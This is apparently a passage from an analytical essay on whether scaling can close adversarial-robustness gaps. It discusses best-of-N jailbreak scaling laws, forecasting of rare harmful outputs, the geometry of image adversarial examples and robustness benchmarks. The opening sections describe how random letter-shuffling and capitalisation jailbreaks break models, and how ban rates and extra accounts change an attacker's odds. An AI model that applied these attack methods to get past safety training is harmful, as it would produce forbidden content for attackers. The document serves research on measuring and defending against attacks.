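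Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a density of that form near zero produces a power law and that, under mild conditions, only such a density can. They were trying to explain a pattern that Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) had found with a simple attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. A program makes random changes to a forbidden request, such as shuffling letters or switching capitals, and submits each version until one works. With up to 10,000 versions per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024.

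*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fits the curve $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=aN^{-b}$, where ASR is the attack success rate and $N$ is the number of versions. The left side is almost equal to the share of requests left unbroken once that share is small. Many models had a similar $b$. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the data, which covered 159 requests, and found exponential decay on each request and a power law only in the average. Llama 3 8B was an exception because its success rate rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request on that model within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

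Under a power law, repeated attempts break the best-protected requests slowly. If $b$ were 0.4, ten times as many attempts would cut the share of requests still unbroken by a factor of only 2.5. This slow decline helps much less against an attacker who will accept any of several forbidden answers, because that attacker can concentrate on the weakest request.

Researchers dispute how well the power law holds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that $p$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This assumption gives a power law when $N$ is large. From 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Inserting each request's measured rate into the basic formula gave an error of 12.04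 points, partly because that method assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. By the thousandth, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attacker on 75%. A test with one attempt per request would have wrongly identified the trained attacker as the greater danger.

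*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent is not fixed. In tests on small open models, with 400 requests and up to 10,000 variations of each, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. At an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of requests still unbroken by a fifth, and at 2 they reduce it by 99%. With more attempts than that, the decline became exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests, because eventually only the hardest is left, and the chance that a single request remains unbroken falls exponentially.

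Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) explain exponential growth differently in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They found that success grows slowly without prompt injection, as a power of the number of samples, and exponentially with it. Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem would predict this change if the injected text raised even the hardest request's $p$ well above zero. Biroli objects that, for a finite list of requests, the growth eventually becomes exponential with any attack, so the exponential shape alone does not show that the attack has changed the underlying law.

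Part of the trouble is statistical. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually fit a straight line to success rates on logarithmic axes, although the points come from the same samples and so are not independent. A power law may also appear only after more attempts than the test included, in which case the line follows a temporary trend. They recommend modelling the spread of $p$ directly and using most of the test attempts on the hardest requests.

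### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer with a few hundred test results may want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 queries will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability $p$ that each test query would produce a particular harmful output. They converted each probability to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and kept the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these top scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers extended the line to forecast the scores for larger numbers of queries.

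Jones and colleagues used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their method based its forecasts on the ten highest scores. When it forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, its prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. A comparison method fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, so typical queries determined its forecast. Across their tests, the bell-curve method underestimated the worst query's probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their own method. A model's behaviour on typical queries was a poor guide to its behaviour on the worst ones, even when all the queries came from the same source.

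These forecasts and the power laws describe attackers who do not learn from earlier attempts. Jones and colleagues assumed that queries come from a fixed distribution. Kazdan and colleagues say that their method excludes attacks in which one attempt depends on the result of another. Search that uses the model's replies to choose its next attempts, like the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues, can be much faster.

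Developers sometimes run this kind of search themselves, without harmful intent. A system may draft $N$ answers, discard those that a learned safety filter rejects, and return the one that a learned scoring model rates highest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, proved that the returned answer can become almost certain to be unsafe as $N$ grows, even if the filter and the scoring model have arbitrarily small average errors. This happens when unsafe answers that pass the filter are more likely than safe ones to get extreme scores. In a simplified case, suppose safe answers never score above 90 and one draft in 10,000 is an unsafe answer that passes the filter and scores 95. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever its drafts include one of these. With 1,000 drafts, the chance is 9.5%, by the same formula as for an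 attacker with 1,000 attempts.

### From an error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues worked out what an image classifier's error rate implies for an attacker who can choose how to change the image. Take a correctly classified image $x_0$, described by $n$ numbers, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number. Let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the classifier is linear, so that its error set is a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let $d$ be the distance from $x_0$ to this boundary.

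Whether a noisy copy crosses the boundary depends only on the part of the noise that points straight at it. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is. The error rate is therefore $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours in $32\times32$ pixels. With $\sigma=0.1$, the noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}=5.54$. If 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, the nearest error is only $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=0.1\times2.33=0.23$ away. Random noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, nearly all of them useless to an attacker, who can instead put the whole length of an alteration into the one direction that matters.

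The table applies the formula to lower error rates, still with $\sigma=0.1$. The middle column gives the number of random noisy copies needed for a 63% chance of an error.

| Error rate in noise | Blind attempts | Distance to nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.23 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 1 million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 0.60 |
| $10^{-15}$ | $10^{15}$ | 0.79 |

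Reducing the error rate $\mu$ from 1% to one in a million makes blind search take 10,000 times as many attempts but only about doubles the distance $d$ to the nearest error. The normal distribution's tail shrinks roughly as $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the distance grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $1/\mu$.

The attacker still has to find the right direction. In a linear classifier, the gradient is exactly that direction, so an attacker with access to the model's internals needs one calculation. An attacker who sees only the classifier's numerical score can find the same direction with 3,073 queries, by changing each of the 3,072 input numbers in turn and recording how the score changes. Neither number depends on the error rate. At an error rate of one in a billion, random noise would take about a billion attempts, while this method would still take about three thousand. Search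 is harder against a real network, whose decision boundary is curved, and against a service that returns only a label.

### How closely real networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with a multi-step gradient attack. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's linear prediction. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts an error of that type at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, it found an error at 0.024. The network that departed most from the prediction had undergone adversarial training, and its errors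 were farther away than predicted.

A flat boundary might seem an unlucky shape that better training could avoid. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, shows that in one respect it is the best shape available. Let $q$ be the distribution of noisy copies and $E$ any error set with probability $\mu$ under $q$. For every distance $\epsilon$,

$$P_{x\sim q}\big[d(x,E)\le\epsilon\big]\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

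and the two sides are equal when $E$ is a half-space. Now set $\epsilon=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the distance from the earlier formula. If $\mu$ is below one half, the right side becomes $\Phi(0)=\tfrac12$, so at least half of all noisy copies are within that distance of an error.

The theorem resembles an older one, which says that a circular field needs the least fence for its area. A half-space gains the least probability, among error sets that are equally probable under normal noise, when each is expanded by a given distance in every direction. An error set of any other shape, such as many small pockets, has more edge for its size, so at least as many noisy copies lie within that distance of it.

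To see how much room for improvement remained, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran a 200-step search for a nearby error from each copy. In all five networks, the median distance to an error was already close to the theorem's upper limit. Changing the shape of the error set could therefore increase that distance very little for noisy images, and a larger increase would require a lower error rate in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had increased the distance mainly by lowering that rate.

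Lowering the error rate in noise is difficult. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of $\sigma=0.15$, and it correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of new ones. They also calculated that keeping errors more than 5.0 away from an ImageNet image would require an error rate below $10^{-15}$, even in very strong noise with $\sigma=0.6$. Changes smaller than 5.0 are almost invisible in images of that size.

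### What a lower error rate costs in compute

Scaling laws can be used to estimate how much compute such reductions require. Suppose the error rate falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-a}$. Dividing the error rate by $R$ then takes $R^{1/a}$ times as much compute. Cutting it from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, would take $10^8$ times as much compute with $a=0.5$ and $10^{40}$ times as much with $a=0.1$. These exponents are not measurements of a particular system, but they illustrate how much the required compute depends on $a$.

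With that compute, the defender would make a blind attacker need 10,000 times as many attempts and, in the linear case, move the nearest error about twice as far away. The number of attempts a blind attacker needs grows as $C^a$. To double it, the defender would need four times the compute with $a=0.5$ and 1,024 times with $a=0.1$. If a blind attacker doubled the number of attempts whenever the defender doubled its compute, the defence would keep pace only if $a$ were at least 1. Howe and colleagues use a similar curve for the attacker, whose success rate at first grows as a power of the attacker's compute.

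This comparison concerns rates of growth, but the starting amounts matter too. A developer trains a model once and can spread the cost over millions of users, while an attacker pays for every attempt. A defender that starts far enough ahead might stay safe for years even as its lead shrinks. But the error rate might also reach the floor in its scaling law. If that floor were one in 100,000, further scaling would not make blind search more expensive once the model reached it.

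### Limits of the argument

The isoperimetric inequality links error rate to the distance to an error only for noise around an image. Nobody knows the distribution of ordinary photographs well enough to prove a similar link for them. The inequality also limits the distance from typical noisy copies, not from the clean image. Suppose a classifier were wrong only about copies whose noise is longer than 5.7, which is about 1% of them in the CIFAR-10 example. The errors would form a shell around the clean image, and an attacker starting from that image would have to travel 5.7 to reach one instead of 0.23. The theorem would still hold, since a typical noisy copy would be less than 0.2 from the shell. The real networks tested did not behave like this, but the theorem does not rule it out.

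Ford and colleagues found one clear exception to the usual pattern. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small alterations but was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network (78.2% against 96.9% at $\sigma=0.3$). It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes and makes its decision boundary far from flat. A defender can therefore increase the distance to the nearest error without first reducing errors in noise, at least on a task this simple.

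A modest increase in the distance to the nearest error can also be decisive if the threat model sets a fixed limit on changes to the input. An attacker who may alter a CIFAR-10 image by no more than 0.3 can defeat the linear classifier with a 1% error rate in noise, but not the one with a 0.01% rate, whose nearest error is 0.37 away. No comparable calculation exists for language models, because there is no accepted measure of distance for deciding which rewordings of a request count as small.

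Low error rates do give real protection against blind attackers. With a million attempts at $p=10^{-9}$, the chance of even one success is about 0.1%. The protection is stronger when somebody is watching. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $r$. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)r}.$$

With $p=0.1\%$ and $r=1\%$, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%, whereas an attacker with unlimited attempts would be certain to succeed eventually. Opening 25 accounts brings the chance back up to 91%, so the protection depends on how hard new accounts are to get and on the attempt limits that real products impose.

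Bans cannot limit an attacker who practises in private on a copy of the model. For the same reason, a long record of failed attacks is weak evidence about a skilled attacker. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. If those attempts had been random draws from one distribution, they would show with 95% confidence that $p$ was below 0.05% for that distribution. Willison thought training against injection appeared to make such attacks much harder, but still advised against using a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

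## Was robustness harder than the gaps that closed?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast AI progress on four benchmarks. Three measure average-case performance: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level) and Something Something v2 (video recognition). The fourth is robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The table compares their forecasts for the first year with the results.

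| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Only robust accuracy fell short of the forecast. That fits the claim's fourth premise, that the gaps that closed were in average-case performance. But the forecasters missed by much more on the two language tests, MATH and MMLU, than on CIFAR-10. The results for both language tests fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability ranges, while the other two results fell inside them.

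The contrast grew in the following years. The contestants had expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025. On Metaculus, another forecasting platform, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* resolved at 69.6% for June 2023, and *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% for 1 January 2025, six months before the contest's final date. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues reported the best accuracy under attack in 2024, 74%. From June 2022, the error rate on MATH fell by 90%, from 49.7% to 5.2%, while the error rate under attack on CIFAR-10 fell by 22%, from 33.4% to 26%, over a slightly shorter period.

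### What four benchmarks can show

Four benchmarks are weak evidence, and the two big surprises, on MMLU and MATH, probably had the same cause. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 held the MMLU record, and a further-trained version of it held the MATH record. Something Something v2 involves no attacker, yet performance on it beat the forecast by only 2.3 points. The results therefore fit the theory that language models improved unexpectedly fast about as well as the theory that average-case performance improves faster than worst-case performance.

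Scores can also fall short of forecasts on benchmarks without an attacker. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for five benchmarks with the scores at the end of 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real problems in Python programs, the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 80.9%. That shortfall is nearly twice the one on CIFAR-10. On the other four benchmarks, which also have no attacker, scores matched or exceeded the forecasts.

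Poorly motivated forecasters are a less convincing explanation. The prizes in Steinhardt's contest came to only about $20 per participant for each question, but Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, around $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026. A model reached 50.3% in 2022, which was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The contest only partly supports premise 1, that scaling reliably lowers average error. Steinhardt attributed the 2023 progress on MMLU mainly to scaling up. On MATH, the 2022 record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. By Steinhardt's reasoning, a larger and better-trained model accounted for about 6 of the roughly 19 points gained in the next year. He suspected that much of the rest came from training on step-by-step solutions. Average error fell steeply, but new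 methods and specialised data contributed to the drop.

### Three meanings of difficulty

Premise 4 is that the record results from the measure rather than the difficulty of the task. Difficulty can mean that people find the task hard, that a model needs a lot of data to learn it, or that learning it takes a lot of computation.

If difficulty means difficulty for people, robustness should have been the easier gap to close, but the opposite happened. A child can recognise a horse in a small photograph, and shifting each pixel by 8/255 of its range makes little difference. FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 mathematics questions, some of which challenge even Fields Medal winners. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams totalling about forty outstanding undergraduates and subject experts had 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini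 beat the average team, though not the combined score of all eight.

The best FrontierMath score was 2.0% when Epoch AI began collecting its forecasts for 2025, and 40.7% at the end of that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts it at 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Models therefore came close to a perfect score on a test that is too hard for most mathematicians, while they still had trouble classifying small photographs of ten kinds of object under adversarial attack.

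In the other two senses, the data and the computation required, robustness does seem harder. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) cites proofs that learning to withstand every allowed change can take arbitrarily more examples than ordinary learning. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much computation human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take, and the amount is far beyond any feasible budget. With current methods, recognizing objects such as horses this robustly would therefore take more computation than research mathematics.

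These requirements come from the worst-case measure itself, since ordinary networks learn the same photographs and labels with few resources. We can therefore contrast the measure with the difficulty, as Premise 4 does, only if "difficulty" means difficulty for people.

### The same photographs with and without search

The closest thing to a controlled experiment keeps the network, photographs, labels and pixel limit fixed, and changes only how the alterations are chosen. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* includes such a comparison for CIFAR-10, with a pixel limit of 8/255. One test used 100 random alterations of each photograph, and the other used a multi-step gradient search.

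| Training method | Unaltered | Random alterations | Searched alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% |
| Training for nearly all random alterations | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial training | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% |

Random alterations lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by three percentage points, and alterations found by search lowered it by 93. The network classified 79.17% of the photographs correctly under at least 99 in 100 random alterations. It classified only 1.25% correctly under search, so at least 77.9% of all the photographs met the 99-in-100 standard and still failed under search. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already reported a large gap between random noise and search on real data.

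The second row of the table shows the result of training for the random measure. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* introduces a method that trains a network to be right on nearly all alterations while tolerating errors on a small share of the worst ones. The share of photographs with at least 99% success under random alterations rose from 79.17% to 88.55%, which cut the share falling short of that standard by almost half. Accuracy under search stayed near zero, so the method gave no benefit against an attacker.

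The same experiments also allow the reverse comparison, with the measure fixed and the task varied. Networks trained adversarially had 47.07% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 44.89% on photographs of house numbers. On handwritten digits, the figure was 94.45%, about five points below the same network's accuracy on unaltered digits, even though the attacker could shift each pixel almost ten times as far. A better attack might lower these figures, but the difference between tasks is large.

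A worst-case measure alone therefore does not keep a gap open. Images of digits are mostly black and white, so a network can cancel small changes by rounding each pixel. The network that Ford and colleagues examined seems to have done this. Rounding a colour photograph would destroy much of the information needed to recognise it. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case measure explains why an ordinary network's accuracy collapses, but the task itself helps explain why adversarial training recovers only half of it.

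### Photographs selected because a classifier failed

Some benchmarks consist of inputs that earlier models got wrong. Their makers search for these failures once and publish them as a test that doesn't change as new models appear. If the robustness gap persists because the search for failures continues, scaling should be able to close the gaps on these tests, even when the first models score very poorly.

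Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built an image-classification test called ImageNet-A. They downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of object from public websites and discarded every one that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labelled correctly. They also discarded those where it gave the right label more than 15% confidence. This filter left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. A second filter, which limited how often the same mistake could appear, left 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 clear ones by hand. The full test has 7,500 unaltered photographs.

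DenseNet-121, a classifier that played no part in selecting ImageNet-A's unusual photographs, scored about 2% on them. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard photographs of the same 200 kinds of object, and the researchers estimated that humans would score about 90% on ImageNet-A. Ten times as much training data raised accuracy by less than ten points. Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist small pixel changes, lowered accuracy.

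By April 2025 the gap had closed. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 92.6% accuracy for a model with 1.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.4 billion captioned images. Smaller versions scored lower, with 89.0% at 0.3 billion parameters and 62.4% at 0.1 billion. They had learned partly from the largest model, which probably raised their scores. Some test photographs may have been among the training images, since both came from the public web, but models from other developers also scored around 90%.

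The largest model did better on ImageNet-A than on the standard ImageNet test, where it scored 85.4%. One reason is that the standard test has 1,000 possible labels instead of 200. Another is that the images in ImageNet-A were chosen because ResNet-50 mislabelled them, not because the new model did. Anyone could filter images the same way using the new model, which would then score zero on the resulting test by construction. If it mislabelled only 1% of the original dragonfly pictures, more than 800 would be left for the new test.

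### Questions written to fool a model

Gaps on fixed tests written by people have closed more slowly. Adversarial NLI tests natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. People wrote the statements to make the leading models of the time fail, in three rounds, and the third is the hardest. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that even Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model from Meta, did not exceed 70% on that round. Guessing would give about 33%.

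Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) report more recent scores for six small and mid-sized open models in *The ROI of Small Examples*. They used the third round of Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI*, a collection of reading questions that people wrote to defeat question-answering systems. The table gives the best result for two model families, along with the ImageNet-A figures. The language tests use F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed and wrong answers.

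| Fixed test | Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Perception Encoder | 62.4 (0.1 billion parameters) | 92.6 (1.9 billion) |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | Qwen 3 | 53.2 (4 billion) | 64.1 (30 billion) |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | Gemma 3 | 51.9 (4 billion) | 66.8 (27 billion) |
| Beat the AI | Qwen 3 | 59.5 (4 billion) | 67.9 (30 billion) |
| Beat the AI | Gemma 3 | 60.0 (4 billion) | 68.5 (27 billion) |

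Larger models did better in every case, as premise 1 predicts, though the improvement may appear only after a lot of training. Madaan and colleagues trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from scratch on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The smaller model never rose above chance on three of five inference tests, while the larger one soon outperformed it on most of them. A researcher who trained only the smaller model might have concluded that scaling did not work.

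Nobody is adapting the questions in Adversarial NLI to these models, so an active attacker cannot explain why the scores are still low. This is a problem for any argument that infers the effect of search from slow progress alone. Part of the explanation may be that neither study tested the frontier models of 2026, which could score much higher. Developers have also had little reason to work on the test. Madaan and colleagues found a reported inference score for only one major language model release, GPT-3's.

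Doubtful labels may also limit the scores. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 supposed errors by Llama 3.1 405B on MNLI, an inference test without deliberate traps, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one example, 31 of 100 people agreed with the model's answer, which had been marked wrong. If Adversarial NLI has many questions like that, even a perfect reader would not score 100%.

The format of the prompt matters too. The smaller Gemma model scored 38.4 on *Beat the AI* without examples and 60.0 with 41 short ones. Perez and colleagues measured 66.7 for the same model on Natural Questions, whose questions were not written to trick models. The passages there are much longer, so the comparison is rough, but the model was far from perfect on ordinary questions too.

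### New questions in 2026

People can also write new questions after a model comes out, and those who did so for Adversarial NLI found new errors in each round. The relevant question for the frontier models of late 2026 is whether simple new prompts still expose mistakes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The team at Google chose prompts that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail, and grouped them into families of four related prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They passed every family when one correct answer out of four was enough, but only 85.8% of families on average when all four had to be correct.

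Independent errors would explain most of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would be right four times in a row 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text and symbols.

The new prompts therefore still produced a few errors. All 18 models received the same prompts, so nobody used a model's own replies to search for its weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues used searches of that kind to break most of the defences they tested. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but failure rates of 2% to 4% on new questions are what one would expect if scaling had removed most ordinary errors and left some for an attacker to look for.

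### Money and effort

A company can sell a model that is good at mathematics, programming or exams, but a robust CIFAR-10 classifier has little commercial value. Developers trained very large language models for general use, and those models also raised the scores on MATH and MMLU. Adversarial robustness received a great deal of academic attention (Carlini counted more than 9,000 papers), but the number of papers is weak evidence of how much computing power the researchers had. Progress on Adversarial NLI was slow after developers lost interest in it, which suggests that neglect can slow progress on a benchmark even when no attacker is involved.

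Unequal effort could explain why adversarial training has not recovered more of the accuracy lost under attack, but it cannot explain the loss itself. The same ordinary CIFAR-10 network, from a single training run, scored 91.31% under random alterations and 1.25% under alterations found by search.

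## What larger models and more compute have done for robustness

Benchmark records reflect money, fashion and new methods as well as scale, but controlled experiments can isolate the effect of scale. Researchers train a series of models that differ in size, data or compute, attack them all in the same way, and measure how quickly the attacks become less effective as scale increases. These experiments test premise 3, that scaling at feasible rates is too slow to defeat search.

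### CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size

Most tests of robustness on images now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Against attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) observed that the leading networks were often very large and came from industrial laboratories, and asked how much longer computing power could keep improving robustness.

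They trained 320 networks adversarially, with 36 million to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million computer-generated images. At each level of training compute $F$, they took the best result and fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy} = C\,F^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.01, so ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%.

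Taken literally, this curve implies that going from 60% to 71% would take about 20 million times as much compute. Other researchers had already reached 71% with far less, using more generated images and better training methods, so the exponent applies only to the methods and data in the experiment. Small details of training also mattered. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published network with a reported accuracy of 63.6% but reached only 59.9%. On their curve, closing that gap would take more than 100 times as much compute.

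Bartoldson and colleagues scaled the data as well. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators of different quality. The researchers then fitted a scaling law of the usual form, with two constants that depend on the image quality $q$:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B_q}{M^{\beta}} + L_{\infty,q}.$$

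As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $M$ the amount of training data. Better images lowered the floor $L_{\infty,q}$.

According to the fits, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million did one percentage point better. The largest run used 300 million different generated images and more than $10^{21}$ operations, and set the record of 73.71%.

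Under the same attack and the same pixel limit, larger networks trained on more data resisted more often. At least for these networks, this refutes the strong reading of premise 3, that scaling never helps against search. The slow rate of improvement fits the weak reading. Reaching human-level accuracy, about 90%, would take an estimated $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times the compute of the record run, for another 17 points. That averages a little under two points for each tenfold increase in compute.

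### Attacked photographs that people also get wrong

The fitted curve levels off near 90% even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. This may be because an attack can change what a tiny photograph shows, making the original label wrong.

To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled each one. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, and GPT-4 scored 44%. Assuming that people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.5%. The people did considerably better on the unaltered versions of the difficult images, so the attack caused many of their errors.

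The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, most people made the same mistake as the network, because the image now seemed to show a different object. The others showed no clear object.

Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points. Wrong labels therefore help explain why no classifier can score 100% on this test, but not why the network does worse than people.

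Three people from one team are a small sample, and the comparison favours them because the attack program searched for changes that would fool the network, not the people. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite evidence that attacks on adversarially trained networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary networks do. As networks become more robust, more of the remaining successful attacks may change what the picture shows, which is possible even within a pixel limit of 8/255.

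### The image records in 2026

The CIFAR-10 record of 2024 still stood in 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with the best ordinary networks. The newest of the 186 dated from 2024. The table combines the two sources. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test and pixel limit | Best ordinary network, unaltered images | Robust record holder, unaltered images | Robust record holder, attacked images |
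|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet figure may be too high. That network uses MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, adding MeanSparse to the record network seemed to raise its accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse then lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. RobustBench reports a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25% under an adapted attack. Bunzel's ImageNet figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so an adapted attack might lower it too.

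Error rates have fallen by a much larger proportion on unaltered images than under attack. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the error rate fell by about 90%, from 4.8% for the ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 to 0.5% for the best one. Under attack, the lowest error rate fell by about half, from 56% to 26%. Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. When Bunzel compared networks of the same design, the robust ones were 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test.

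Researchers may have lost interest in these benchmarks, so the lack of newer entries does not show that 2026 methods could do no better.

### Larger vision models and ready-made alterations

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found steadier gains from scale. They tested 36 vision models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate, averaged over six kinds of alteration, followed the line

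$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\log_{10}x,$$

where $x$ is the number of training images. It falls from about 36% for the smallest training set to 23% for the largest. Ten times as many parameters lowered the rate by 13.4 points. The models with more parameters tended to have more data as well, so the two trends partly measure the same improvement. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3%.

The alterations explain much of the contrast with CIFAR-10. They were random changes, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture, added objects, common image corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same kinds of object. The attacker had no access to a model's design, parameters or gradients. The renderings and corruptions came from existing collections, and the researchers tried the same set configurations of the patterns on every model. This is much closer to testing a network on random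 alterations than to searching for the one that defeats it. The results are therefore good evidence for premise 1, that scaling lowers average error, even on unusual images, but they are weak evidence about robustness to an attacker who adapts.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a network on images with some of the patterns. It learned to cope with new shapes but not new colours. Six people could still recognise pictures covered with one of the most damaging patterns, and were right more than 93% of the time at every strength.

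### Go programs

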